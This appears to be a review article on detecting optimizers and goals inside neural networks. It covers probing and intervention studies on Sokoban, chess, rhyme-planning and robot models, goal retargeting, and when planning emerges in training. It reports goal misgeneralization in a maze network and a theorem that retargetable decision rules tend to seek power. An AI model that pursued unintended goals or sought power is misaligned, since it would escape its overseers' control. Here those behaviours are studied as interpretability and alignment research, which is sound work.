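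Other researchers have looked for criteria that require fewer choices by an observer. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) studied the boundary problem in simple simulated worlds that follow the same laws everywhere, and found no accepted formal method for picking out the separate things in them. Many candidate methods identify patterns at one moment and then match them with patterns at the next, which becomes ambiguous when two similar patterns collide. He proposed treating a pattern spread over space and time as one thing if each part makes the other parts more probable. Living organisms meet this criterion, but so do soap bubbles, so it can identify a thing's boundary without showing that the thing contains an agent.

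*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent must transform the information it receives in a way that cannot be reversed, and that the transformation itself must be able to change over time. A thermostat reduces an exact temperature to "on" or "off", from which the temperature cannot be recovered, but it always uses the same rule. It would therefore fail the second requirement, unless the system under study also included the engineers who can replace that rule.

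## Looking inside for represented outcomes and search

The tests described so far measure only behaviour, so they cannot show whether a network compares options before it acts, as the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires. Researchers can now look for this comparison directly in some networks. They look for a represented outcome, a pattern inside the network that stands for something that has not happened yet and that the network uses to choose its next action.

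As a network processes an input, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Parameters stay fixed after training, but activations are different for every input. A typical study has five steps:

1. Choose a future event that a planning network would need to represent, such as the direction in which a box will leave a square.
2. Record the activations over many runs, and train a probe, a small model that tries to read the event from them.
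3. Train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If it does as well, the probe may be working out the answer by itself.
4. Change the activations so that the probe reads a different event, but leave the input alone.
5. Check whether the network now behaves as the new reading predicts, and whether it does so more often than after a random change of the same size.

Suppose the activations for one square are just two numbers. The probe's score for "left" is the first number, and its score for "never", meaning that no box will leave the square, is the second. If the numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, the probe's output is "never". Adding 1 to the first number makes them 1.2 and 0.9, and the output changes to "left". If the network then pushes a box left from that square, it was probably using the information that the probe detects.

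### Why decoding does not show use

Steps 4 and 5 are necessary because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Similarly, a spectator might predict a chess player's move from the direction of her gaze, but turning her head would not change the move.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured this gap in a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle game. Their probe for the agent's own future movements had an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100 (F1 falls when a probe misses events or gives false positives). But when they changed what the probe read, the agent's action changed to match in 7.1 percent of cases. Their probe for the movements of boxes had an F1 score of 86.4, and the same kind of change worked in 49.3 percent of cases.

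A weak result can also mean that researchers changed the wrong activations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the earlier probes had relied partly on activations that vary with the plan but don't carry it. On a more lenient measure, which counts a success if any alternative direction works, interventions using the old probe for the agent's movements changed the agent's action in 20.7 percent of cases, while changing only the activations that carry the plan did so in 53.2 percent.

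### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays 8-by-8 levels with four boxes. The network had learned to choose rewarding moves through reinforcement learning, without being given a planning procedure or a model of what its moves would do. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps some activations from one move to the next.

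For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square and had 160 parameters, far too few to solve the puzzle. Both did much better than probes trained on the raw input. The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

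To check whether the network used these paths, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long route. They counted a trial as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

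| Layer changed | Agent rerouted, trained probe | Agent rerouted, untrained probe | Box rerouted, trained probe | Box rerouted, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes succeeded about 30 percent of the time in five of the six conditions, probably because any large disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. The trained probes still did much better in every condition. However, the levels were simple, and the 200 of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 figure of 49.3 percent comes from much harder standard levels. They found that when they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

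When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of a level, the decoded plan came steadily closer to what the agent later did. During training, the decoded plans and the benefit from extra time appeared together. In the 2024 experiments, making the agent stand still for six moves raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. The agent also sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to pause for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early circles, which suggests that most of them serve to give the network more time to compute.

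In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues explained much of how the network builds its plan. They found the plan in 59 of the network's 96 channels. Each channel is a grid of activations, with one number for each square. For example, a high number in one of the "right" channels means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier moves cut the success rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

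The network starts short path segments next to the boxes and targets. It extends them with each pass, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

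### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which chooses a move after a single pass through 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version did not, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve these puzzles.

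The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered position, such as one with a pawn missing, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network became less likely to choose the correct move, the original activations for that square held information needed to choose that move.

The network keeps separate activations for each square, so researchers could look for future moves on the squares where pieces would land. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. Patching the tenth-layer activations for the landing square of the player's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most important other square, excluding the first move's landing square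 and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy.

These experiments followed only the best line of play, so they could not show whether the network compares that line with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly by position.

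The network can look ahead to the right move and still play a wrong one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results on these puzzles as on solved ones, though some effects were smaller. In 87.3 percent of the 8,648 puzzles, the solution involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered it away from safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of them.

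Leela's network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97 percent of these failures, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would therefore nearly always have chosen the correct one. The network's choice depends on both look-ahead and learned preferences, and the preferences sometimes override the look-ahead. Researchers who find search inside a model still have to check how much that search affects the output.

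### Rhymes in language models

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could choose the final word before it starts the second line, or write the line and look for a rhyme at the end. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. Several studies from 2026 tested open models for the same behavior and got mixed results.

*What's the plan?* (2026) separates two requirements for planning. In forward planning, a representation of the rhyme appears by the end of the first line. In backward planning, that representation shapes the words leading up to the rhyme, much as a planned "elephant" requires "an" before it. The researchers tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model by adding the average difference between its activations for two rhymes, and found that this altered both kinds of planning.

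*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tried a stricter test of backward planning on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The study then gave the unsteered model the words it had written under steering, without the final word. If those words had led towards the new rhyme, the model should have completed the line with it. Instead, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the study used only couplets that the models had already rhymed successfully. The paper still concluded that strong backward planning was absent.

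These results all indicate that at least the larger models store a rhyme in advance and use it. They conflict on whether the models choose the words in between in order to reach that rhyme. A change in those words after steering is weaker evidence of such a choice than it seems, because steering can alter a line without making the new rhyme easier to reach.

It is also unclear how large a model has to be before it plans. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and found clear signs of planning at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested, whereas the study of 23 models reported planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. The studies used different measures, so one might detect a weak effect that the other misses.

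### Maps and routes in a language model

Arghal and colleagues, who found that GPT-OSS-20B sometimes collected a useless key, also looked for maps and plans inside the model. Its behaviour on their grids was otherwise consistent. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When the key did open a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

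A probe correctly labeled about 70 percent of the squares as wall, open space, agent or goal, using the model's activations from before the model began to reason. A simpler, linear probe labeled only 39.1 percent correctly on grids where the larger probe reached 75.7 percent. The decoded maps were blurred, but even on the largest grids they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

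The researchers then asked which moves would have been best if the decoded map had been correct. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves were right on its decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But a wrong move can also be right on a blurred map by luck, so the figure needs to be compared with results from randomly blurred maps. Across grid sizes, about 87 percent of the model's moves were best on the real map and 82.5 percent on the decoded one, so the decoded map was not a better overall guide to its behaviour.

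To look for plans, they trained another probe to output the next ten moves at once, so that it could not base later moves on its earlier predictions. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned about the grid and 66.5 percent afterwards, against 25 percent for random guessing. From activations before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so only 0.1 percent of the time, but on an open grid, a probe that detected only the two directions leading towards the goal, and chose between them at random for each move, would succeed about 3 percent of the time. The evidence for a stored plan of several moves is therefore modest.

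The interventions were less successful than those on the Sokoban and chess networks. The researchers ran the model on a second grid, with the agent or the goal moved, and copied activations from that run into the original run. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying the grid's activations at all layers at once could change the move, but this is close to showing the model a different grid. The model may spread the information over many layers, or the probes may have read information that the model does not use to choose its moves, and these experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

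### Classifying networks by their activations

All these studies looked for a particular plan or map. In 2024, Xu and Rivera tried a more general approach, training a classifier to predict from a network's activations whether the network is goal-directed. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained it on networks that had learned from either sparse or dense feedback, and treated sparse feedback as the sign of goal-directedness. A robot in a maze, for example, gets sparse feedback if it is rewarded only for reaching the exit, and dense feedback if every step is scored.

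The weakness of this approach is its training labels. A classifier that was right 95 percent of the time would show that it can recognize how a network was trained. It would measure goal-directedness only if sparse feedback makes networks more goal-directed than dense feedback does, and the classifier's accuracy cannot establish that. The Sokoban network's training included a small penalty for every step and a reward for every box placed on a target, so a classifier with these labels might put it on the less goal-directed side, even though its plans are unusually well documented.

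Rajcic and Søgaard object to reading goals from a network's internals at all. They argue that different mechanisms can implement the same goal, and that a goal may depend partly on the system's surroundings. For instance, a mouse might be searching for cheese even if it is aware only of looking for something yellow. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Probes given the networks' parameters identified the task no better than chance.

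Their experiment is a good reason to doubt that a probe trained on some networks will work on unrelated ones. It is a weaker objection to the Sokoban research, in which researchers read activations within one network and confirmed the readings by intervening. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same kind of plan representation in four more networks they trained separately, although these shared one design and one task.

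### Is any of this search?

A navigation app that has saved one route has a plan but isn't searching. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban-playing network they studied does not search. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, and the levels on which the network needed more thinking time were not the ones on which A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

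The 2025 paper, from an overlapping team, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that this settles whether any agents are mesa-optimizers. The conclusion changed partly because they had now seen routes compete, and the rest of the change depends on what counts as scoring a plan. In this network, the activations that represent a route also serve as its score, because the route with stronger activations wins.

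These scores do not match the reward used in training. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a route of 14 steps earns 0.4 points less than one of 10. The activations don't record a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of that route meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network has an objective if, as Evan Hubinger suggested, an objective is whatever quantity ranks the candidates, but it probably does not have one under Abram Demski's stronger reading, which requires the system to store its objective separately from its knowledge of the world.

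Researchers can break search into four quantities and examine each separately: how many candidates the system compares, how far ahead it looks, how much of the work it does at run time instead of during training, and how separate the scoring is from the rest of the computation.

| System | Candidates compared | Depth | Work at run time | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | Many partial routes | Whole route | Nearly all | Separate formula |
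| Leela with tree search | As many lines as its budget allows | Many moves | Depends on its budget | Separate estimate of winning chances |
| Sokoban network | Competing routes, for several boxes at once | About 50 steps | Three passes per move, more if it pauses | Merged with the routes |
| Leela's network alone | Probably several lines | Up to seven moves | One pass | No separate step identified |
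| Language model planning a rhyme | Unclear | One line of verse | One pass per token | Unclear |
| GPT-OSS-20B on a grid | Unclear | Perhaps a few moves | Written reasoning before each move | Unclear |
| Lookup table | None | None | Retrieval only | None |

A good cut-off is hard to find in any column. Requiring at least two candidates would exclude the lookup table but include any network that scores all the legal moves in its last layer and picks the highest, even if it never looks ahead. Depth is hard to compare across tasks. The Sokoban probe could predict over 90 percent of box movements 50 steps ahead, but many steps along a corridor are forced, while each move in a chess line involves a choice. Scoring can be fully separate from the plan, as in A*, or merged with it, as in the Sokoban network, and other designs could fall in between.

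As with robustness to different disturbances, the four quantities don't give a single ranking of systems. The Sokoban network plans further ahead than Leela's network, but it has no separate score. A system with a separate score might look only one move ahead.

### From direct to amortized optimization

Beren Millidge distinguishes optimizers by how much work they do at run time. Direct optimizers compute each answer from scratch, while amortized optimizers apply a mapping they have already learned. Some later writers treat these as the ends of a spectrum and see people and other sophisticated systems as mixtures of both.

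A single program such as Leela can move along this spectrum. Its network ranks the moves to explore, and its tree search examines them. With no budget for search, the program plays the network's top-ranked move. As the budget rises from 10 positions to 1,000 to 100,000, the choice of move depends more on the search, but the program doesn't change in kind at any particular budget above zero.

Training shifts work from the tree search to the network. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, the network learns to predict how often the search visits each move. If a search visits three moves 70, 20 and 10 times, the network is trained to give them probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. This stores the results of millions of direct calculations in the network's parameters. The trained network still does some look-ahead in each pass, so it isn't purely amortized.

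One way to place a system on the spectrum is to give it more time and see how much it improves. A lookup table gains nothing, while A* can solve larger maps given enough time and memory. The Sokoban network falls between them. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage to let it play on larger grids, it solved simple zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on every larger one, however long they let it run. In the 2025 work, the team made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. Its failures on larger grids came partly from trouble keeping long paths stable, which extra time alone did not fix.

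## Testing whether a system's goal can be changed while its skill stays

A route planner works as well for a new destination as for the old one, because it stores the destination separately from its map and search procedure. If a trained network also stores its goal separately from its skill, researchers should be able to find the goal, replace it, and see the network apply the same skill to the new one.

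In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed making AI systems safe by changing their goals while keeping their skills, an approach he called "Just Retarget the Search". His essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that an advanced AI has a general search process whose target can be changed, and an internal concept close to what people would like it to pursue, such as its user's intentions. Engineers would find both and make the concept the target of the search. This would prevent the AI from having an objective its developers never chose, but they would still have to choose a good one.

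### How much skill belongs to the old goal

Commenters on the essay doubted that a system would work as well after such a change. One cited Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with specialized rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. Someone could change its goal to having as many pawns as possible, but those rules and its tables of solved endgames would then be useless.

A* can have the same weakness, because it relies on estimates of the distance remaining. If someone changes the destination but keeps the estimates for the old one, A* will still find a route, but it may examine many more options and return a longer route. Wentworth replied that a general search process can produce its own estimates. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works as an estimate for any exit.

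Wentworth argued that people must have a retargetable search process, because a manager can ask an employee to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and the employee will work out how. He granted that most people act mainly from habit. A commenter disagreed with him, expecting an adult to be hard to retarget even with full access to the brain.

### The procedure

The dispute is about how much of a system's skill depends on its present goal, and an experiment can measure this:

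1. Find the part of the system that seems to represent the goal, using probes or by comparing activations under different goals.
2. Replace it with the representation of another goal, and leave the input alone.
3. Measure how often the system achieves the new goal. Compare this with an unedited system that receives the new goal in the normal way, and with random edits of the same size.
4. Check whether the system has lost any general skill, such as the ability to avoid obstacles.
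5. Repeat this with many goals, including some that the system never pursued in training.

Suppose a robot normally completes 80 percent of its tasks. After the edit, it completes the new task in 60 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent after random edits. The edit has redirected (60 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 71 percent, of the available skill.

A fall in success at the old goal is not enough to show that a system's goal has changed while its skill stayed. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested simulated robots that receive a learned direction towards the goal as an input. Reversing that direction cut their success rate in a U-shaped maze from 45.8 to 0.2 percent. The robots clearly use the direction, but they would also have failed if their ability to steer had been damaged.

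*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) gave a clearer result for step 4. It studied a model that navigates the streets of Manhattan and found activations that encode the direction to the destination. When the researchers imposed another direction, the model followed it for all 16 compass bearings they tried. When they removed the direction, the model reached its destination less often but still made legal moves. Its knowledge of the streets was therefore at least partly separate from its goal.

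### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to retarget a trained network. The network had learned to reach a piece of cheese that always lay near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In mazes where the two routes diverged, predictions of whether the network would reach the cheese, based on three distances such as the number of steps to the cheese, were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would.

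About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers found 11 channels in which high activations marked the cheese's position. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. When the other maze had the cheese in a different place, the network's most likely move where the routes diverged changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent, so the channels carried mostly, but not only, information about the cheese's position.

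To retarget the network, they chose a square in the maze and set one activation out of 32,768, at the matching position, to +5.5. The network often went towards that square and ignored the cheese. For each target square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that led directly there. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

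Those averages make retargeting look more reliable than it was. If every move on a ten-move path has a probability of 0.647, the chance of following the whole path without a wrong move is 1.3 percent. The averages also combine easy targets with hard ones, since retargeting worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the network usually still went to the top right. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

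The edits also may not have changed the goal, only where the network located the cheese. Similarly, a driver who moves the "home" label on a route planner's map will arrive somewhere new, but the destination is still home. In another of the experiments, subtracting the activations that cheese normally adds often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which supports this reading. Making the network seek a different object would have been stronger evidence that its goal can be replaced.

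### Robots and language models

More recent experiments use robot models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) studied one such model, π0.5, in simulation. The instruction was to pick up the bowl on the stove and put it on a plate. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They switched off 16 features linked to "stove" and switched on 16 linked to "wooden cabinet", without changing the instruction.

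The robot then took the bowl from the cabinet in 20 of 20 runs. Editing random features never had this effect. An unedited robot instructed to fetch that bowl also succeeded in 20 of 20 runs, so the edit did not measurably reduce the robot's skill. For the change from "cabinet" to "stove", editing 16 features worked in only 8 of 20 runs, but editing a larger set worked in all 20.

These edits were made just after the network's input, where they closely resemble changing a word in the instruction. Edits deeper in the network, which has 18 layers numbered from 0, were less effective. Replacing all the activations for the goal word worked up to layer 6 when the two instructions differed in an object's location, but only up to layer 2 when they differed in the object itself. Replacing the activations for the whole instruction and the camera images worked up to layer 13.

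*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) found a similar limit in OpenVLA, another robot model. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the instruction's activations at layer 8 made the robot do a different task in 12 of 18 runs. At layers 12 to 20, fixed additions and one-time replacements failed in all 158 runs. OpenVLA outputs each movement as several numbers, one after another. A one-time replacement at layer 16 changed the first number but hardly affected the rest, because the model still had access to the original instruction when it computed them. Replacing the activations for every number at layer 24 worked in 15 of 18 runs. These samples are small, and even 0 successes in 18 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18 percent.

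Other attempts failed. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tried to steer π0.5 towards red or yellow packets by adding directions associated with each colour. The results overlapped with those from random directions, while naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. Arghal and colleagues could not redirect GPT-OSS-20B by editing one layer at a time. Some language models may not yet have a goal to replace at the point of intervention. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) intervened at the line break of a couplet to change any planned rhyme in several small models. This had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 lines, and the models seemed to choose the rhyme only when they reached it.

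### A theorem about retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define retargetability formally. They consider a decision rule with an adjustable setting θ, such as a list of rewards. A and B are two sets of outcomes, and f(A | θ) is the probability that the rule picks an outcome in A. A permutation φ rearranges the setting, for example by swapping two rewards. The rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a φ such that, for every θ,

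if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

In other words, one rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into a setting that favours B.

Their example is the video game Pac-Man, with three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A player that maximizes reward chooses death in the two cases where death is worth 10. Swapping the rewards for death and the cherry in those two cases gives two cases where the player survives, and swapping the rewards for death and the apple instead gives two more. The player therefore survives in four of the six cases.

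The general theorem extends this count. If n permutations each turn settings that favour A into settings that favour B, and no two of them produce the same setting, then at least n times as many rearrangements of any setting favour B as favour A. An agent that stays alive and keeps its options open can usually reach more outcomes than one that doesn't, so Turner and Tadepalli conclude that retargetable decision rules tend to seek power for most settings of their parameters. "Most" here counts every rearrangement equally, but engineers don't choose rewards at random from these rearrangements.

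The proof doesn't assume any internal search. One of the paper's decision rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and gives death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. This six-entry lookup table is retargetable. Another rule picks one of the three outcomes at random, whatever its setting. It never makes death more likely than survival, so it meets the condition automatically and counts as retargetable, even though nobody can redirect it.

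When Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to learned behaviour, the decision rule is the whole training process and the setting is the reward function. A training process can therefore be retargetable even if the network it produces cannot be redirected afterwards. To be retargetable, the process also needs enough skill to reach the alternatives. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards can retarget it to another room.

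### Dials and indexed tables

A thermostat passes the retargeting test without any search, since turning its dial from 18 to 22 °C doesn't affect its ability to hold a temperature. A lookup table can pass too. Someone could run A* between every pair of junctions on a map and store the first turn of each route in a table, with one column per destination. A user could then change the destination by switching columns, and the directions would be as good as those from A*.

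A system can search and still fail the test. The Sokoban network compares routes, but its scores are merged with the routes, so there is no separate score to replace. Whether a system can be retargeted at all is therefore weak evidence about whether it searches. The size of the edit and the range of goals it can install are more informative.

| System | Edit needed for a new destination | If a new junction opens |
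|---|---|---|
| A* planner | One number | Someone adds its roads to the map |
| Table for one destination | About 1,000 entries | Someone works out the new routes |
| Table for every destination | One number | Someone works out about 2,000 new entries |

Naming one of 1,000 destinations takes about 10 bits, but rewriting the single-destination table takes about 2,000 if each entry picks one of four roads. Nearly all of these bits describe how to reach the destination, so the person making the edit supplies the skill. If the edit could be any size, every network would be retargetable, because an engineer could replace all its parameters with those of another network.

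Counting the numbers that change can be misleading, however. The edit to OpenVLA at layer 8 added thousands of numbers, but Srivastava and Aqlan got them by running the model on both instructions and recording the differences, so they had to supply only the other instruction.

Psychologists use a similar limit to distinguish goals from habits in animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers move the water in a maze that a rat has already learned. If the rat stops going to the old location after very little further training, the researchers take this as evidence that the rat represents a goal.

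An edit's strength matters as well as how much information it contains. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) asked whether steering changes the information a model works with or only pushes it towards a certain output. They trained one model to keep an editable internal value, and when they changed that value, the model applied its next operation to the new one. But in two tests of ordinary steering, changes as large as the natural differences between tasks had little effect. An edit that works only when it is much stronger than any natural change may be forcing an output without giving the model a new goal.

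The evidence from π0.5 is better in this respect. Adding the average difference between two goal words redirected the robot in 5 to 9 of 10 runs at its natural strength and in 8 to 10 at twice that strength. But with another type of sparse autoencoder, random edits redirected it in up to 17 of 20 runs. Those edits were typically 16 to 54 times as large as the real difference between the words, so step 3 requires random edits to be the same size as the edit being tested.

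The range of goals is harder to measure, because a count depends on the units. A dial marked in tenths of a degree has ten times as many settings as one marked in whole degrees, but both only set a temperature. How much the goals differ is a better guide than how many there are, especially if they include goals that nobody prepared the system for. If a small edit installs such a goal and the system achieves it, stored responses are unlikely to explain the success, since the system must have worked out at least part of the solution when it ran.

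The robot experiments did not go that far, because the goals they installed came from the models' training tasks. OpenVLA also had trouble with unfamiliar goals in its written instructions. When Srivastava and Aqlan told it not to do one of its ten tasks, it did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and stalled in the rest. When they asked for new combinations of objects and places, it sometimes did a familiar task instead, such as putting the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese.

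## Testing whether planning appears suddenly or gradually in training

The Sokoban network began training with random parameters and no ability to plan, and by the end it formed plans that researchers could read and change. Most studies of planning examine only the finished network, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess engine Leela, but how planning develops during training is also evidence about whether optimizers are a separate kind of system. If planning appears within a short stretch of training, it probably depends on a distinct mechanism, which would favour the view that optimizers are a separate kind. Planning that grows slowly from the start is more likely to be a matter of degree.

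Neither inference is safe by itself. A student whose knowledge grows a little every day can go from failing an exam to passing it overnight, because the exam has a pass mark. Conversely, if a network learned each of 1,000 puzzles suddenly but at different times, its average score would rise smoothly.

"Sudden" also has three meanings here. Performance is sudden if the success rate rises sharply over a short part of training. A mechanism is sudden if the internal process behind that success forms quickly. An ability is sudden across model sizes if models below some size lack it and slightly larger ones have it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, mechanics may spend a month assembling an engine that then starts within a second, so its performance is sudden but its mechanism is not.

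### How to run the test

1. Save copies of the network, called checkpoints, often enough for any change to span several of them. If an ability takes 2 million steps to develop and the checkpoints are 10 million steps apart, it will seem to appear all at once.
2. At each checkpoint, measure behaviour on a continuous scale, such as the share of correct steps, as well as by the success rate.
3. At each checkpoint, train new probes to read the network's plans, then change the activations to check that the network uses them.
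4. Repeat the training with many random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples.
5. Check whether the scores of the different runs form two groups. Hartigan's dip test does this by measuring how far the scores depart from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak.

Averaging the runs can hide a sudden jump. Suppose ten runs each jump from 0 to 100 percent, the first after 10 million steps, the second after 20 million, and so on up to 100 million. The average then rises by 10 points every 10 million steps, which looks gradual.

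### How the Sokoban plans developed

Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million moves and saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million. For each checkpoint, they trained new probes to predict where the agent and the boxes would go. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve only if it first stood still for five moves, which gave the network extra time to compute.

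Probes could read the agent's plans from early in training. At 50 million moves, the probes were still somewhat less accurate than on the finished agent, so the plans probably kept improving slightly. The agent began to benefit from extra time in the same early period, and this benefit was strongly correlated with the probes' accuracy. The agent benefited reliably only at checkpoints where its plans were already fairly well formed.

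This timing supports the view that the agent uses the extra time to plan, but it is weaker evidence about whether planning appeared suddenly. The correlation would be strong whether the checkpoints fell into two clusters, one with neither property and one with both, or were spread evenly along a line. However, Bush and colleagues describe a period in which the representations became "increasingly well-developed", which fits a fast rise better than a jump between two checkpoints.

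Part of the rise in the probes' accuracy may have nothing to do with planning. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so no probe could predict its path well, whatever the network was computing, and prediction gets easier as the agent's behaviour becomes more regular. Another measure in the paper, which compares the accuracy of the decoded plan at the beginning and end of five moves when the agent stands still, is less open to this objection. The researchers applied it at each checkpoint and found that the agent's ability to improve its plan during this time also appeared early. More regular behaviour alone wouldn't explain why a plan becomes more accurate while the agent waits.

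These results come from one training run, and the researchers changed the plans only in the finished agent. The results therefore show that the mechanism developed early and fairly quickly, but not that it appeared in a single step.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much eight extra thinking steps helped their own Sokoban agent over the course of training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. The agent had probably learned to solve the medium levels without extra time, which left less room for improvement, rather than lost its ability to plan. Testing only medium levels would have made its planning ability appear to rise and then fall.

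### Jumps that come from the metric

Much of the debate about sudden change concerns language models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that the share of exactly correct answers can jump while the probability a model assigns to each correct token rises smoothly.

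Planning is especially prone to this effect, because many plans work only if every step is right. If each step is independently right with probability p, such a plan with 20 steps succeeds with probability p^20.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 20-step plan | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

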